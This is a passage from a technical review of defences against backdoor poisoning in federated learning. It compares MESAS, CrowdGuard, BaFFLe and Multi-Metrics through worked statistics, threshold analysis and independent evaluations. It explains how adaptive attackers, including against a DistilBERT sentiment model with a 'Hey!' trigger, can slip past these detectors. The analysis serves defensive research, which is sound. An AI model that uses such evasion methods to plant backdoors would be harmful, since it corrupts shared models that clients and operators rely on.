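With ten values on each side, the corresponding p-value is less than one in a million. The server divides the values into two clusters, one from 1.00 to 1.10 and the other from 1.50 to 1.58, and rejects the nine models in the smaller cluster. On the second pass, the median of the remaining eleven values is 1.05. The values above and below it are the same distances away, 0.01 to 0.05, so the tests find no difference and the loop stops.

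The other checks contribute less in this example. The three-sigma rule flags nothing because the nine high values raise the mean and standard deviation so far that the accepted range runs from about 0.5 to 2.0. That rule is useful against a lone outlier, which the t-test handles badly. Levene's test also flags nothing, since the nine poisoned values lie as close together as the benign ones and only the benign value of 1.10 stands apart. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives a p-value of about 0.0002, which counts as an alarm only at some thresholds.

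If the nine poisoned models had EUCL values between 1.00 and 1.10, this measure would not reveal them, and the server would depend on the other five measures or on other layers.

### What the original tests found

Krauß and Dmitrienko tested MESAS against nine poisoning methods. In their main experiment, backdoor accuracy was 1.85% with MESAS, the same as with FoolsGold, so MESAS evidently also rejected all nine poisoned models and kept the eleven benign ones.

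MESAS achieved its more impressive result on data skewed differently from client to client, which Krauß and Dmitrienko call inter-client non-IID. MESAS reduced backdoor accuracy from 77.37% without a defence to 2.37%, while the rival defences in the comparison left it between 52.75% and 89.55%.

A client with unusual data can have unusual values in all six measures, so it is not obvious why six should cope with unequal data so much better than one or two. A likely reason is that poisoned and benign models differ in particular layers or measures even when their overall distances overlap. The attackers in such an experiment also resemble one another because they share a trigger and a target label, whereas benign clients with different data are unusual in different ways. This resemblance would help a clustering step find the attackers, provided that some measure in some layer separates them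 from the benign clients.

The evaluation covered text as well as images. It used DistilBERT, a compact language model, as the sentiment classifier with the "Hey!" trigger described earlier. Parameter measures carry over easily to text because they do not depend on the type of input. MESAS added 24.37 seconds of computation on average, which is little for a server that must wait for its clients to finish training.

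MESAS did worse in a test of clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker leaves the labels of the training samples correct. Krauß and Dmitrienko report an "FNR", or false-negative rate, of 81% for this case. If the test used the standard twenty clients in a single round, this almost certainly means that MESAS rejected nine of the eleven benign models, which is 81.8%. A false-negative rate would usually be the share of poisoned models that MESAS missed, but with nine poisoned models the nearest possible rates are 78% (seven missed) and 89% (eight missed). A server that regularly rejected this many benign models would throw away most of the honest clients' work, even if it kept every backdoor out.

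All these figures describe the global model after a single attacked round, so they measure how well MESAS separates twenty models at one point in training. They don't measure what happens when an attacker returns repeatedly.

### Attackers who imitate several measures

Krauß and Dmitrienko argue that earlier defences faced attackers who were too weak because they usually adapted to one measure at a time. They define a strong adaptive adversary as one who can adapt to several objectives at once, and they tried to attack MESAS in this way. They made four of the measures match those of benign models at the same time, but failed when they added COUNT.

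Neural networks are trained by calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect the quantity being minimized, then adjusting the parameters to reduce it. This works for EUCL because a slightly smaller change to a parameter gives a slightly smaller distance. COUNT, however, depends only on the sign of each change. If training raised a parameter by 0.003, raising it by 0.002 instead would leave COUNT unchanged. COUNT jumps only when a change crosses zero, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and does not show ordinary training which way to move the parameters.

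This is a real obstacle to one way of searching for a suitable model, but it does not show that no such model exists. COUNT reduces a layer with thousands or millions of parameters to a single whole number, so many different updates share the same number. The attack's failure is therefore good evidence about the attacks that MESAS tested, but much weaker evidence about others.

Later work co-written by both designers of MESAS makes the limits of that evidence clearer. *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Krauß, König and colleagues, 2024) reports an automated attacker that can keep several measures within their normal ranges at once, and describes it as a challenge to defences that rely on multiple measures. *Hammer and Anvil* predicts, without testing this, that an attacker who knows the benign updates could defeat MESAS.

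The adversarial dilemma still gives MESAS some protection. Each additional measure narrows the set of models that look normal, and a backdoored model has to fall within that set. An attacker may be able to match all six measures only with a backdoor too weak to survive averaging. This depends on how wide the normal ranges are, which depends on how much the benign clients differ and where the server sets its threshold.

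### Thresholds and false alarms

Krauß and Dmitrienko used a significance level of 0.0001, 0.001 or 0.03, depending on how the data were distributed among the clients. They knew the distribution because they had created it for their experiments. Someone running a real server doesn't know it, because the clients' data are private, and so may not know which level to use.

Another invented example shows how much can depend on the significance level. Suppose all twenty clients are benign. Ten have EUCL values from 1.00 to 1.09 in steps of 0.01, and the other ten, whose data are more varied, have values from 1.10 to 1.55 in steps of 0.05. The values have a long upper tail but no gap that would suggest two groups. The t-test gives *t* ≈ 3.7 and a p-value of about 0.002. This is not significant at a level of 0.001 or 0.0001, but it is at 0.03, and the clustering step would then cut off benign clients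 from one end of the range.

The number of tests adds to the problem. For a network with 20 layers, the server examines 21 sets of parameters, counting the whole model as one. With six measures and three tests for each, that makes

21 × 6 × 3 = 378

p-values in every pass, before the three-sigma rule. If the p-values were valid and no client were malicious, the expected number below the threshold would be 378 times the significance level. The chance of at least one false alarm also depends on how far the tests are independent of each other, and the last column of the table assumes that they are. These are calculations from the published settings, not measured error rates.

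| Significance level | Expected false alarms per pass | Chance of at least one, if the tests are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 0.001 | 0.4 | 31% |
| 0.03 | 11.3 | nearly 100% |

The usual remedy is to divide the acceptable overall error rate by the number of tests. For an overall rate of 3%, this gives about 0.00008 per test, close to the strictest of the three levels. The level of 0.03 might suit a single test. If one alarm in any layer were enough to start the clustering, a server using that level would reject some models in practically every round, and each further pass through the loop would add 378 tests that could each raise a false alarm.

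Neither assumption holds exactly. The 378 results are far from independent, because the three tests are run on the same twenty numbers and a client with a large EUCL value will often also have a large VAR and MAX. False alarms therefore tend to cluster, so a round with no false alarms is more likely than the table suggests. The p-values are also doubtful, because the tests assume two independent samples, but MESAS creates its two samples by cutting one sorted list in half. If the benign values have a longer tail on one side, as in the example above, the halves differ even when nobody is attacking, and the real error rate can be higher than the nominal one.

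The strictest level, 0.0001, has the opposite defect. With twenty models, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test could never raise an alarm at this level on the first pass. The median lies midway between the tenth and eleventh values, so the smallest distance from it is the same on both sides, and the two sets of distances can never be completely separate. The test's exact p-value therefore cannot fall below about 0.0002, however far away the poisoned models lie.

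*Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* (Ali, Nepal and colleagues, 2024) tested MESAS without any attackers, which gives some evidence of how much false alarms reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the final model had a main-task accuracy of 72%, compared with 74% for plain averaging. On GTSRB, which contains German traffic signs in 43 classes, it reached 87%, compared with 93%. On the easy handwritten digits of MNIST, there was no difference. FLAME had the same accuracy as MESAS on all three datasets, so the loss is not unusual for a filter of this kind. The loss would probably be larger with unequal data, since a rejected client may then be the only one with many examples of some label.

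### Tests by other researchers

Ali and colleagues also tested MESAS with attackers present. They kept its poisoned-model rate of 0.45 but applied it to a population of 100 clients, from which the server drew ten at random in each round. Although the 45 attackers were a minority overall, with random draws they should outnumber the benign clients in about 25% of rounds and equal them in about another 25%, so the benign majority assumption fails in about half of all rounds. When the attackers are in the majority, a rule that rejects the smaller cluster tends to reject the benign models.

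The table gives the CIFAR-10 results in per cent. The Neurotoxin attack places the backdoor in parameters that benign training seldom changes, and the attack in the last row limits how far the poisoned model departs from a clean one.

| Attack | Plain averaging: main-task accuracy | Plain averaging: backdoor accuracy | MESAS: main-task accuracy | MESAS: backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger | 64 | 97 | 29 | 13 |
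| Invisible trigger | 67 | 100 | 64 | 26 |
| Neurotoxin | 69 | 73 | 18 | 93 |
| Adaptive trigger | 73 | 73 | 16 | 29 |

MESAS lowered backdoor accuracy in three of the four cases, but in two of those it did so by producing a model that was useless for its main task. With plain averaging, main-task accuracy stayed at 64% or more under the same attacks, so MESAS caused most of the damage. On the traffic signs, main-task accuracy under MESAS fell to between 9% and 30%. Ali and colleagues attribute this instability to the way MESAS's measures depend on one another. They also see an advantage in it, because an operator will notice that such a model is broken and not trust it. On MNIST an operator would have had no such warning, because under three of the four attacks the model had a main-task accuracy of 98% or 99% and a backdoor accuracy of 100%.

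Ali and colleagues found that MESAS worked well when benign clients outnumbered attackers in every round, which agrees with the original results. Their experiment is therefore mainly evidence against the assumption that every round has a benign majority.

*TrojanDam* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results for MESAS, even though the benign clients did have a majority. Its tests also used 100 clients and drew ten per round, but in most tests only one of the ten was malicious. The attack on CIFAR-10 began at round 430 and usually continued for 600 rounds. Across fourteen combinations of trigger and training method, backdoor accuracy under MESAS ended between 59.95% and 99.73%. In eight of the fourteen, it was higher than when the server used no detector and only limited the size of the updates.

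MESAS also did badly on unevenly split data, which had been its particular strength. The next table shows results for a blended backdoor, whose trigger is a faint second image or noise pattern laid over the whole picture. The rows run from the least to the most uneven Dirichlet split, and the figures are percentages.

| α | No detector: backdoor accuracy | MESAS: backdoor accuracy | No detector: main-task accuracy | MESAS: main-task accuracy |
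|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 79.49 | 80.38 | 90.43 | 88.10 |
| 0.5 | 82.24 | 82.66 | 89.46 | 88.81 |
| 0.2 | 66.13 | 80.41 | 88.09 | 82.87 |

With the most uneven split, MESAS raised backdoor accuracy by about 14 percentage points and lowered main-task accuracy by about five, as one would expect if it rejected unusual benign models and kept the poisoned one. MESAS helped in some other settings. On VGG16, an older type of image network, it reduced the backdoor accuracy of one blended attack from 85.12% to 62.13%, still above the 60% at which Krauß and Dmitrienko call an attack successful.

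The length of the attack is probably part of the explanation. A detector that catches nine in ten poisoned models looks good in a single round, but over 600 rounds with one attacker each it lets about 60 through. Dai and colleagues observed this kind of accumulation with FreqFed, which looks for anomalies in the frequency patterns of a model's parameters. FreqFed at first detected over 90% of the poisoned updates from attackers who had split a trigger among themselves, but backdoor accuracy still rose to about 40% by round 600. As the backdoor became established in the global model, the poisoned updates became harder to tell from benign ones, the detection rate fell below 80%, and backdoor accuracy eventually passed 90%.

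The number of models per round may matter as much. The tests in MESAS have far less to work with when they compare ten models instead of twenty, as a calculation from the procedure described above shows:

- The three-sigma rule cannot raise an alarm, because no value among ten can lie more than three standard deviations from their mean.
- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares five values with five, and its exact p-value cannot fall below about 0.08.
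- In the t-test, a single poisoned model raises the average on its side of the median but raises the estimated uncertainty just as fast. However extreme the model is, *t* only approaches 1, which is far from significant.
- Levene's test in its original form reaches a p-value of about 0.028 at best against a single extreme model, barely under the loosest of the three thresholds. A common variant that uses medians does worse.

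A lone attacker among ten clients would therefore escape nearly all of these checks, even if its measures differed greatly from those of the benign models. Among twenty clients, the three-sigma rule could still detect it.

The t-test detects several attackers more easily than one, but ten models are still too few for the stricter thresholds. If four of the ten are malicious and perfectly separated from the rest, *t* can reach at most 4. The p-value is then about 0.004, which is significant at 0.03 but not at 0.001. When Dai and colleagues tested MESAS with four attackers in every round, it left the blended backdoor at 79.76%, down from 89.03% without a detector. FoolsGold, which needs no significance test and benefits from comparing several similar attackers, reduced it to 13.10%.

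Dai and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, TrojanDam, which trains the global model in advance to leave less room for a backdoor instead of trying to detect poisoned models. Ali and colleagues also had a rival defence. According to *Hammer and Anvil*, the code of MESAS is not public, so both teams presumably had to write their own versions and choose a significance level for conditions that the original experiments did not cover. A poor choice could explain some of the loss of main-task accuracy, but not the three-sigma rule's failure to flag any model in a round of ten, which no p-value threshold would change.

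## CrowdGuard: clients compare hidden-layer outputs

CrowdGuard compares how models behave on the clients' own data, whereas MESAS and the four older defences compare the models' parameters. The server sends every local model to every client. Each client runs the models on its data, compares their hidden-layer outputs and votes on which models to reject. This lets CrowdGuard use ordinary data that the server lacks, but it also requires clients to examine one another's models, and some of those clients may be attackers.

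### Models inside protected enclaves

A local model can reveal information about its client's data. Known attacks can detect whether a particular record was in a model's training set, and some can reconstruct whole inputs. If every client could read every local model, federated learning would lose much of its privacy.

Rieger and colleagues therefore run the comparison inside trusted execution environments. These are features of a processor that create an enclave, an area of memory that even the machine's own operating system cannot read. Another computer can check which program an enclave is running before it sends any data, a step called attestation. A round of CrowdGuard works as follows:

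1. Each client loads its dataset into its own enclave. The server attests the clients' enclaves. The clients attest the server's enclave too, so that a dishonest server cannot use fake requests to learn about their data.
2. The clients train as usual and send their local models, encrypted, to the server's enclave.
3. The server's enclave sends all the local models to the clients' enclaves.
4. Each client's enclave runs the models on that client's data and returns a vote on each of them.
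5. The server's enclave combines the votes, removes the rejected models and averages the rest.

An enclave keeps the models secret but does not guarantee an honest vote. The program inside it is genuine, but a malicious client chooses its input data. Rieger and colleagues assume that attackers can cast any votes they like.

### From layer outputs to a score

A client feeds each of its data samples to the global model and every local model, and records the outputs of every layer. For each sample and layer, it computes the cosine and Euclidean distances between each local model's outputs and the global model's. It includes all layers because an attacker could otherwise confine the backdoor to layers the client skipped, as happened with FoolsGold.

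These distances alone did not clearly separate the poisoned models from the benign ones. Rieger and colleagues therefore rescale them into what they call the Hidden Layer Backdoor Inspection Metric, or HLBIM. An honest client knows that its own model is benign and can use it as a yardstick. If *d* is the distance for the model under inspection and *d*₀ the distance for the client's own model, the client computes

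*r* = *d* / *d*₀

and then squares *r* − 1 while keeping its sign. A model at the same distance as the client's own scores 0.

Suppose the client's own distance is 0.25 and three other models lie at 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. The ratios are 0.8, 1.2 and 2. Subtracting one gives −0.2, 0.2 and 1, and the signed squares are −0.04, 0.04 and 1. The third model was five times as far from the client's own value as the other two, and after the rescaling it is 25 times as far.

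How well a model stands out depends on the client's own distance, as the same three models show:

| Client's own distance | Score of the model at 0.20 | Score of the model at 0.30 | Score of the model at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 0.50 | −0.36 | −0.16 | 0 |

In the last row, the most distant model hardly stands out because the client's own model has moved just as far. Honest clients can therefore get quite different results when they compare the same models, which is one reason to collect many votes.

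The rescaling helps because the client then averages the scores over all samples with the same label, and squaring gives more weight to a few large distances. For a single sample and layer, it adds no information, since it never changes the order of the models. Suppose one model is as far from the global model as the client's own on 95 of 100 images and three times as far on the other five, while a second model is 1.1 times as far on all 100. If the client's own distance is the same for every image, the two models have the same average distance. But the first has an average score of 5 × 4 / 100 = 0.2, and the second only 0.01. A backdoored model might well behave like the first, reacting strongly to the few clean images that resemble the trigger.

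The client keeps the averages for different labels separate, because the network processes images of the same label similarly, which makes them easier to compare. The network in the main experiments had six layers to compare, counting the final output. A client with images of all ten labels therefore gets 60 scores per model for each of the two distances.

### How a client decides on its vote

The client uses principal component analysis to reduce these scores to one number per model, the weighted sum that varies most from model to model. In Rieger and colleagues' experiments, this sum accounted for more than 65% of the total variation, and usually for more than 80%. Dividing by the client's own distance, instead of using absolute distances, raised the share by 10% on average. However, if benign models differ widely, the sum may mostly reflect differences in their data rather than a backdoor.

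The client then tests whether the resulting numbers form one group. It uses the same median split, tests and three-sigma rule as MESAS, but always at a significance level of 0.01. It also uses a boxplot rule, which marks values far outside the range of the middle half of the numbers.

The boxplot rule fills a gap in MESAS because it would flag a single poisoned model among ten. By the calculation given for MESAS, none of the other checks would do so at the 0.01 level, however extreme the model was. Consistent with this, Rieger and colleagues report that CrowdGuard found a lone attacker among ten clients.

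The same rule also produces false alarms. In its usual form, it flags any value that lies outside the middle half of the data by more than 1.5 times the width of that half. With twenty values from a normal distribution, it flags at least one about 13% of the time even if the client knows the true quartiles, and more often if the client has to estimate them from the same twenty values.

If any check raises an alarm, the client rejects the smaller of two clusters and repeats the analysis, as in MESAS. The repetition helps against attackers who plant several different backdoors. The client stops when the checks find nothing more, or when it has rejected about half of the models. It runs this procedure once with cosine distance and once with Euclidean distance. It then votes against every model rejected in either run, but always votes for its own.

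### How the server combines the votes

A simple majority vote would be fragile. Suppose nine of twenty clients are malicious and accept every model. A majority against a poisoned model takes eleven votes, so the model gets through if even one of the eleven honest clients mistakenly accepts it.

Rieger and colleagues use two stages instead. The server treats each client's votes on all the models as one list. It groups the lists into two clusters and discards the smaller one, on the assumption that most clients are honest. It then adopts the most common remaining list as the final decision.

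Suppose two of the eleven honest clients in the example each overlook a different poisoned model. A simple majority vote would accept both models. CrowdGuard's first stage removes the nine malicious clients' lists. Nine of the remaining eleven lists are identical and correct, so the server rejects all nine poisoned models.

Rieger and colleagues tested this case with each stage alone and with both together. With clustering alone, the server accepted any model that at least one client in the larger cluster had accepted, and it missed two of the nine poisoned models. With counting alone, it missed all nine, presumably because the nine correct lists only tied with nine identical malicious ones. With both stages, it missed none, either here or in four other voting scenarios, including one where some attackers accepted every model and the others rejected every model.

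The second stage works only if honest clients often submit identical lists. If each of the eleven made a different small mistake, all their lists would differ and the server would adopt the list of a single client. Rieger and colleagues report that honest clients rarely vote wrongly, but their voting scenarios include at most two who do.

### What the original tests found

In the default experiment, twenty clients, nine of them malicious, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Each client had 2,560 images, all of a single label, which makes benign models differ about as much as they can. The trigger was a car in front of a striped background, the poisoned-data rate was 0.1, and the attack came after 1,000 rounds of training. The attackers also trained their models to stay close to the global model.

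Rieger and colleagues then changed one condition at a time. CrowdGuard had no missed poisoned models and no rejected benign models in any of the following cases:

- one to nine attackers among twenty clients, one to four among ten, and up to 49 among 100
- poisoned-data rates from 0.1 to 0.9
- data ranging from equal shares to a single label per client, as well as Dirichlet and normal distributions
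- pixel, label-swap and semantic backdoors, including two different backdoors in the same round
- handwritten digits from MNIST with unequal data

Two further tests involved unusual clients. In one, ten clients each held a different label, so no two had any data in common. Four were malicious, and CrowdGuard identified all four. In the other, all twenty clients were benign and 40% shared a main label. CrowdGuard rejected none of them.

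CrowdGuard failed only in the first round of training from random parameters, when it accepted every model, including the poisoned ones. All models change a great deal at that stage, so the poisoned ones do not stand out. Backdoor accuracy in the global model still stayed at 0%, and CrowdGuard found all the attackers from the next round on.

The original results report this failure as a "true-positive rate" of 100%, which makes sense only if "positive" means benign, whereas in the comparison with other defences it means poisoned. The next table therefore gives that comparison as numbers of models, calculated from the published rates. It covers one round of the default experiment, and the accuracies are percentages.

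| Defence | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy | Missed poisoned models (of 9) | Rejected benign models (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 62.0 | – | – |
| None | 80.0 | 61.5 | – | – |
| Differential privacy | 80.0 | 50.6 | – | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | 100 | 61.2 | – | – |
| Median | 0 | 10.0 | – | – |
| FoolsGold | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10 |
| Krum | 100 | 63.8 | 1 | 11 |
| Auror | 80.0 | 68.4 | 9 | 0 |
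| CrowdGuard | 0 | 62.0 | 0 | 0 |

The differential-privacy defence adds noise, as FLAME does, and the median defence takes the median of each parameter instead of the mean. Auror is one of the older clustering defences that always discard the smaller of two groups. In the method of Zhao and colleagues, each client measures the other models' accuracy on its own data. Like CrowdGuard, this method uses the clients' data, but it checks only the models' final answers, which a good backdoor leaves unchanged on ordinary inputs.

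FoolsGold had a backdoor accuracy of 0%, but this was not a real success because it kept only one benign model out of eleven, from a client whose images all had the same label. A model that always predicts the same label scores 10% on ten equally common classes. Krum kept one model, which was poisoned, as in Krauß and Dmitrienko's main experiment.

Some figures in the table may be unreliable. Every backdoor accuracy is 0, 80 or 100%, which suggests that the test set had very few triggered images. A semantic trigger requires real photographs with the right feature, and CIFAR-10 may contain few of them. Auror accepted all twenty models, so it should match plain averaging. But its main-task accuracy is 68.4% and plain averaging's is 61.5%, so the rows may not all come from the same run.

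The limit on how many models a client may reject also helped in the default experiment. With nine attackers among twenty, it takes effect just after a client has rejected the nine poisoned models, so the client can then reject few benign ones. Rieger and colleagues say they added the limit to prevent obvious mistakes in a small number of experiments. It cannot explain the equally perfect results with one attacker among twenty, or with none.

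It is less clear how well CrowdGuard would work over many rounds. MESAS also had excellent results in single rounds, but it did badly when Dai and colleagues attacked it for 600 rounds. Rieger and colleagues report no attack that long on CrowdGuard.

### Attackers without the clients' data

An attacker facing MESAS can compute all six measures in advance because they depend only on the global model and the attacker's own model. CrowdGuard's scores, however, depend on the other clients' data and local models. Rieger and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot access the benign models, and they say adaptive attacks failed mainly because the attacker could not adapt to the other clients' data.

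This is an advantage, but the attacker may not need the same images. A model that responds normally to one set of car photographs will probably respond normally to another. Colluding clients can also pool their data to cover more labels. The argument is therefore stronger for hospitals with unusual patients than for clients whose data resemble a public dataset. Most of the experiments were easier for an attacker, because all clients drew on the same small collection. With 100 clients holding 2,560 images each, the total was 256,000, but the training set had only 50,000, so many clients must have shared images. The test with ten clients and ten separate labels is better evidence for the argument, because the attackers had no images of the honest clients' labels.

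Rieger and colleagues tried several ways of adapting the attack:

- The attackers trained their models to keep the parameters close to the global model. This was part of the default experiment, and the researchers varied its strength over nine settings.
- The attackers first trained a benign model and then trained the poisoned one to reproduce its hidden-layer outputs, which aims directly at CrowdGuard's measure.
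- Two groups of attackers used different poisoned-data rates, 10% and 30%, so that their models would not form a single cluster.
- The attackers used a learning rate a tenth as high, which makes each step of training smaller.

None of these prevented detection. Oddly, the first attack, which ignores hidden-layer outputs, was harder to detect than the second, which imitates them. Rieger and colleagues believe this is because the attackers lacked the honest clients' data, but the second attack may also have been poorly tuned. They give no separate figures for the second attack.

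Every poisoned local model in the experiments had a backdoor accuracy of 100%, but a careful attacker might accept a weaker backdoor to get a more normal model. Rieger and colleagues answer that if an attacker adapts too strongly, the backdoor disappears in the averaging (the adversarial dilemma). That is plausible for extreme adaptation. But nine poisoned models out of twenty have a lot of influence on the average, and there are no results for local models with backdoor accuracies of, say, 70% or 80%.

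*Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) reports that attackers can make their models' hidden-layer outputs more similar to those of benign clients, as measured by centred kernel alignment, a standard way of comparing two sets of outputs. These attackers could not see other clients' data or models either. The comparison did not use HLBIM, so the finding does not show that CrowdGuard would fail, but it weakens the claim that attackers without the clients' data cannot imitate benign behaviour.

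### What CrowdGuard costs

For twenty models, a client's part of the work took 29.5 seconds on average inside an Intel SGX enclave. Running the models on the client's data took 19.7 seconds of this, computing the scores 5.5 and receiving the models 4.0. The same work took 18.1 seconds on the processor without an enclave and 12.8 seconds with a graphics card. Rieger and colleagues point out that these times are short compared with training.

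Memory could be a tighter limit. The client has to hold the layer outputs of the global model and one local model at a time, which came to 94,218 numbers per image, or almost a gigabyte for 2,560 images at four bytes per number. Recent enclaves can hold this much, and a client could also use only some of its images.

Communication grows much faster with the number of clients than in ordinary federated learning, because every client receives every other client's model. A network with eleven million parameters takes up about 44 megabytes. With twenty clients, each would receive about 0.8 gigabytes of other clients' models per round, and the server would send about 17 gigabytes in total. With 100 clients, those figures would rise to about 4.4 and 436 gigabytes. Rieger and colleagues designed CrowdGuard mainly for a small number of organisations with powerful computers, such as hospitals, where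 this much communication is manageable, but it would be hard to justify for thousands of phones.

CrowdGuard also depends on the enclaves being secure. Researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves through side channels, such as the traces a program leaves in the processor's cache. Rieger and colleagues argue that stealing a whole network this way would be very slow, because these attacks leak less than 100 bytes per second. Even at 100 bytes per second, a 44-megabyte model would take about five days. But a typical encryption key is only 32 bytes, and an attacker with the right key could read the models in transit or impersonate an enclave. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge this risk, point to existing countermeasures and exclude attacks on enclaves from their threat model.

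If the enclaves failed, honest clients would lose privacy and attackers might gain access to the benign models. That access would undermine the main argument for why attackers cannot adapt.

CrowdGuard relies on an honest majority twice. A client assumes that the median model is benign and that the smaller cluster is poisoned, and the server assumes that the larger cluster of votes is honest. When all clients in a round vote, an honest majority of clients satisfies both assumptions, because the voters are also the trainers. If some clients lack enclaves, or if the server uses fewer voters to save time, the voters need their own honest majority, which a random selection may not have.

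### Independent tests and use in OpenFL

CrowdGuard's perfect detection rates come from its designers' own experiments. MESAS did badly in independent tests, and such tests of CrowdGuard are hard to find. Testing it in a shared benchmark such as *BackFed*, whose modular design makes it simpler to add defences, would be more informative than another set of experiments by the same team.

CrowdGuard's code is publicly available in a folder of experimental tutorials in OpenFL. OpenFL is an open-source framework for federated learning that grew out of a collaboration between Intel and the University of Pennsylvania on brain-tumour images. Intel also helped fund the research on CrowdGuard. OpenFL's *Releases* mention CrowdGuard once, under version 1.6, as an example that Rieger contributed, and Intel announced it under the heading of community research. In their 2024 conference slides, Rieger and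 colleagues described the method as integrated in OpenFL, which is true in this limited sense.

The project's overview page, Open Federated Learning, lists four standard options for combining updates, such as federated averaging, but neither CrowdGuard nor any other backdoor detector is among them. The page says the programming interface used in the CrowdGuard example is experimental, and it mentions support for enclaves only under the other interface. Running CrowdGuard with its full privacy protection would therefore probably take a good deal of engineering.

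Version 1.8 of OpenFL added cryptographic secure aggregation, which needs no special hardware but hides the local models that CrowdGuard has to inspect. An operator therefore has to choose between secure aggregation and CrowdGuard's inspection, or adopt CrowdGuard's design, in which the enclave averages the models.

### BaFFLe and other detectors that examine behaviour

An earlier defense, BaFFLe (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2021), also had clients judge models on their own data. The server averages all the updates, then asks clients to examine the resulting global model. They look only at its predictions, which they compare with those of earlier global models. Since nobody inspects individual updates, BaFFLe works with secure aggregation and needs no enclaves.

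However, BaFFLe cannot identify which client caused a problem. If the clients detect an attack, the server discards the whole round, including the honest clients' work, and the attacker can try again. BaFFLe also needs some attack-free rounds at the start, so that clients have a trustworthy history for comparison.

Rieger and colleagues compared BaFFLe and CrowdGuard in a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, giving BaFFLe 30 benign rounds to build its history. The attackers reached a backdoor accuracy of 80% under BaFFLe and 0% under CrowdGuard. BaFFLe probably did worse because it checks only the final layer's outputs, where attackers try hardest to keep ordinary answers unchanged. As in the other comparisons, the researchers who ran the experiment had designed one of the methods, in this case CrowdGuard.

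More recent detectors also compare hidden layers but move the work back to the server. In FeRA, a detector by Obioma and colleagues, the server runs every local model on 64 samples. FeRA is based on the observation that a backdoor has to work reliably over many rounds, which tends to make the hidden-layer outputs of poisoned models vary unusually little. It therefore flags clients whose outputs vary little and whose models also closely resemble one another, rather than models that differ from the majority. It also checks separately for oversized updates.

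Obioma and colleagues report an average backdoor accuracy of about 1.67% with unequal data, and say that FeRA works even when the 64 samples come from a different distribution than the clients' data. If so, the server needs neither the clients' data nor a representative dataset of its own, which removes most of CrowdGuard's overhead. But FeRA, like FoolsGold, assumes that attackers resemble each other, so it may have more trouble catching a lone attacker.

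*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) uses a technique from neuroscience that describes a model by how differently it responds to each pair of inputs. Two models are similar if inputs that produce similar responses in one also do so in the other, regardless of the order of their neurons. CrowdGuard can instead compare outputs neuron by neuron, because all local models start from the same global model.

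## Multi-Metrics: combined distances against an attacker who knows the benign updates

Rieger and colleagues designed CrowdGuard on the assumption that attackers cannot see the benign clients' models, but the attacker in *Hammer and Anvil* knows all the benign updates in a round before submitting a poisoned one, and also knows the defence and its settings. The detectors it defeated include Multi-Metrics, which combines three distances. Nobody has tried this attacker on MESAS, so the Multi-Metrics result is the closest evidence on whether using several measures at once protects a server.

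### How Multi-Metrics scores a model

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, start from the observation that one distance catches only the attacks that happen to disturb it. Their detector measures how far each local model lies from the global model in three ways. Two are the Euclidean and cosine distances. The third is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, |*u*₁| + |*u*₂| + …, without squaring them. The server then proceeds as follows:

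1. For each of the three distances, it adds up the absolute differences between a client's value and every other client's value. This gives three sums per client.
2. It combines the three sums into one score.
3. It removes a fixed share of the models, starting with the highest scores, and averages the rest.

Suppose five clients have Euclidean distances of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 2.0. Summing the absolute differences between each client's distance and the other four gives 1.6, 1.3, 1.2, 1.3 and 3.4, so the last client stands out. The median always has the smallest sum, which is why the method needs a benign majority.

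The server cannot simply add the three sums together, because Manhattan distances are far larger numbers than cosine distances. Huang and colleagues use a whitening step, which also takes account of how the sums vary together. If *s* is the list of a client's three sums and Σ is their covariance matrix across all clients, the score is

*δ* = √(*s*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *s*)

With only two sums, *a* and *b*, each in units of its own standard deviation, and a correlation of *r* between them, this becomes

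*δ*² = (*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) / (1 − *r*²)

If two measures have a correlation of 0.9, a client with sums of 3 and 3 scores 3.1, and a client with sums of 3 and 1 scores 4.9. Without any correlation, the scores would be 4.2 and 3.2, so the first client would score higher. Whitening therefore penalises a client most when two measures that normally move together diverge. Such correlations are likely here because, when an update is nearly at right angles to the global model, its length largely determines the cosine distance, as in the two-parameter example.

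The server recomputes Σ in every round, so the weights adapt to the clients' data, but it always removes the same share of models. Multi-Metrics therefore rejects benign models even when nobody is attacking, and if there are more poisoned models than the server removes, some of them remain in the average. The server also weights each client's model in the final average by the amount of data the client reports, which an attacker can exaggerate.

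### Why add the Manhattan distance?

Huang and colleagues justify the Manhattan distance with a theorem about high-dimensional space. For random points with *d* coordinates, the gap between the farthest and the nearest point grows in proportion to √*d* under the Manhattan distance but stays roughly constant under the Euclidean distance. They conclude that the Manhattan distance separates models better when *d* is in the millions.

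This argument leaves out the scale of the distances. Manhattan distances grow in proportion to *d* and Euclidean distances in proportion to √*d*, so the gap relative to the distances shrinks as 1/√*d* in both cases. Whitening removes differences of scale anyway, so a larger absolute gap gives the detector no advantage.

A better reason for using both is that together they show how an update's changes are spread across the parameters. The updates (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) from the MESAS example have the same Euclidean length, but their Manhattan lengths are 4 and 2. MESAS gets similar information from VAR and MAX.

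### What the original tests found

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, split unevenly among the clients (α = 0.5), and four attacks from earlier papers. The table gives backdoor accuracy in per cent.

| Defence | Enlarged update | Trigger split among attackers | Update kept close to the global model | Update kept close, with rare images as triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.80 | 90.44 | 14.44 | 55.10 |
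| Krum | 6.11 | 6.01 | 66.67 | 59.18 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.67 | 91.39 | 17.78 | 60.20 |
| FoolsGold | 6.67 | 3.43 | 14.44 | 45.41 |
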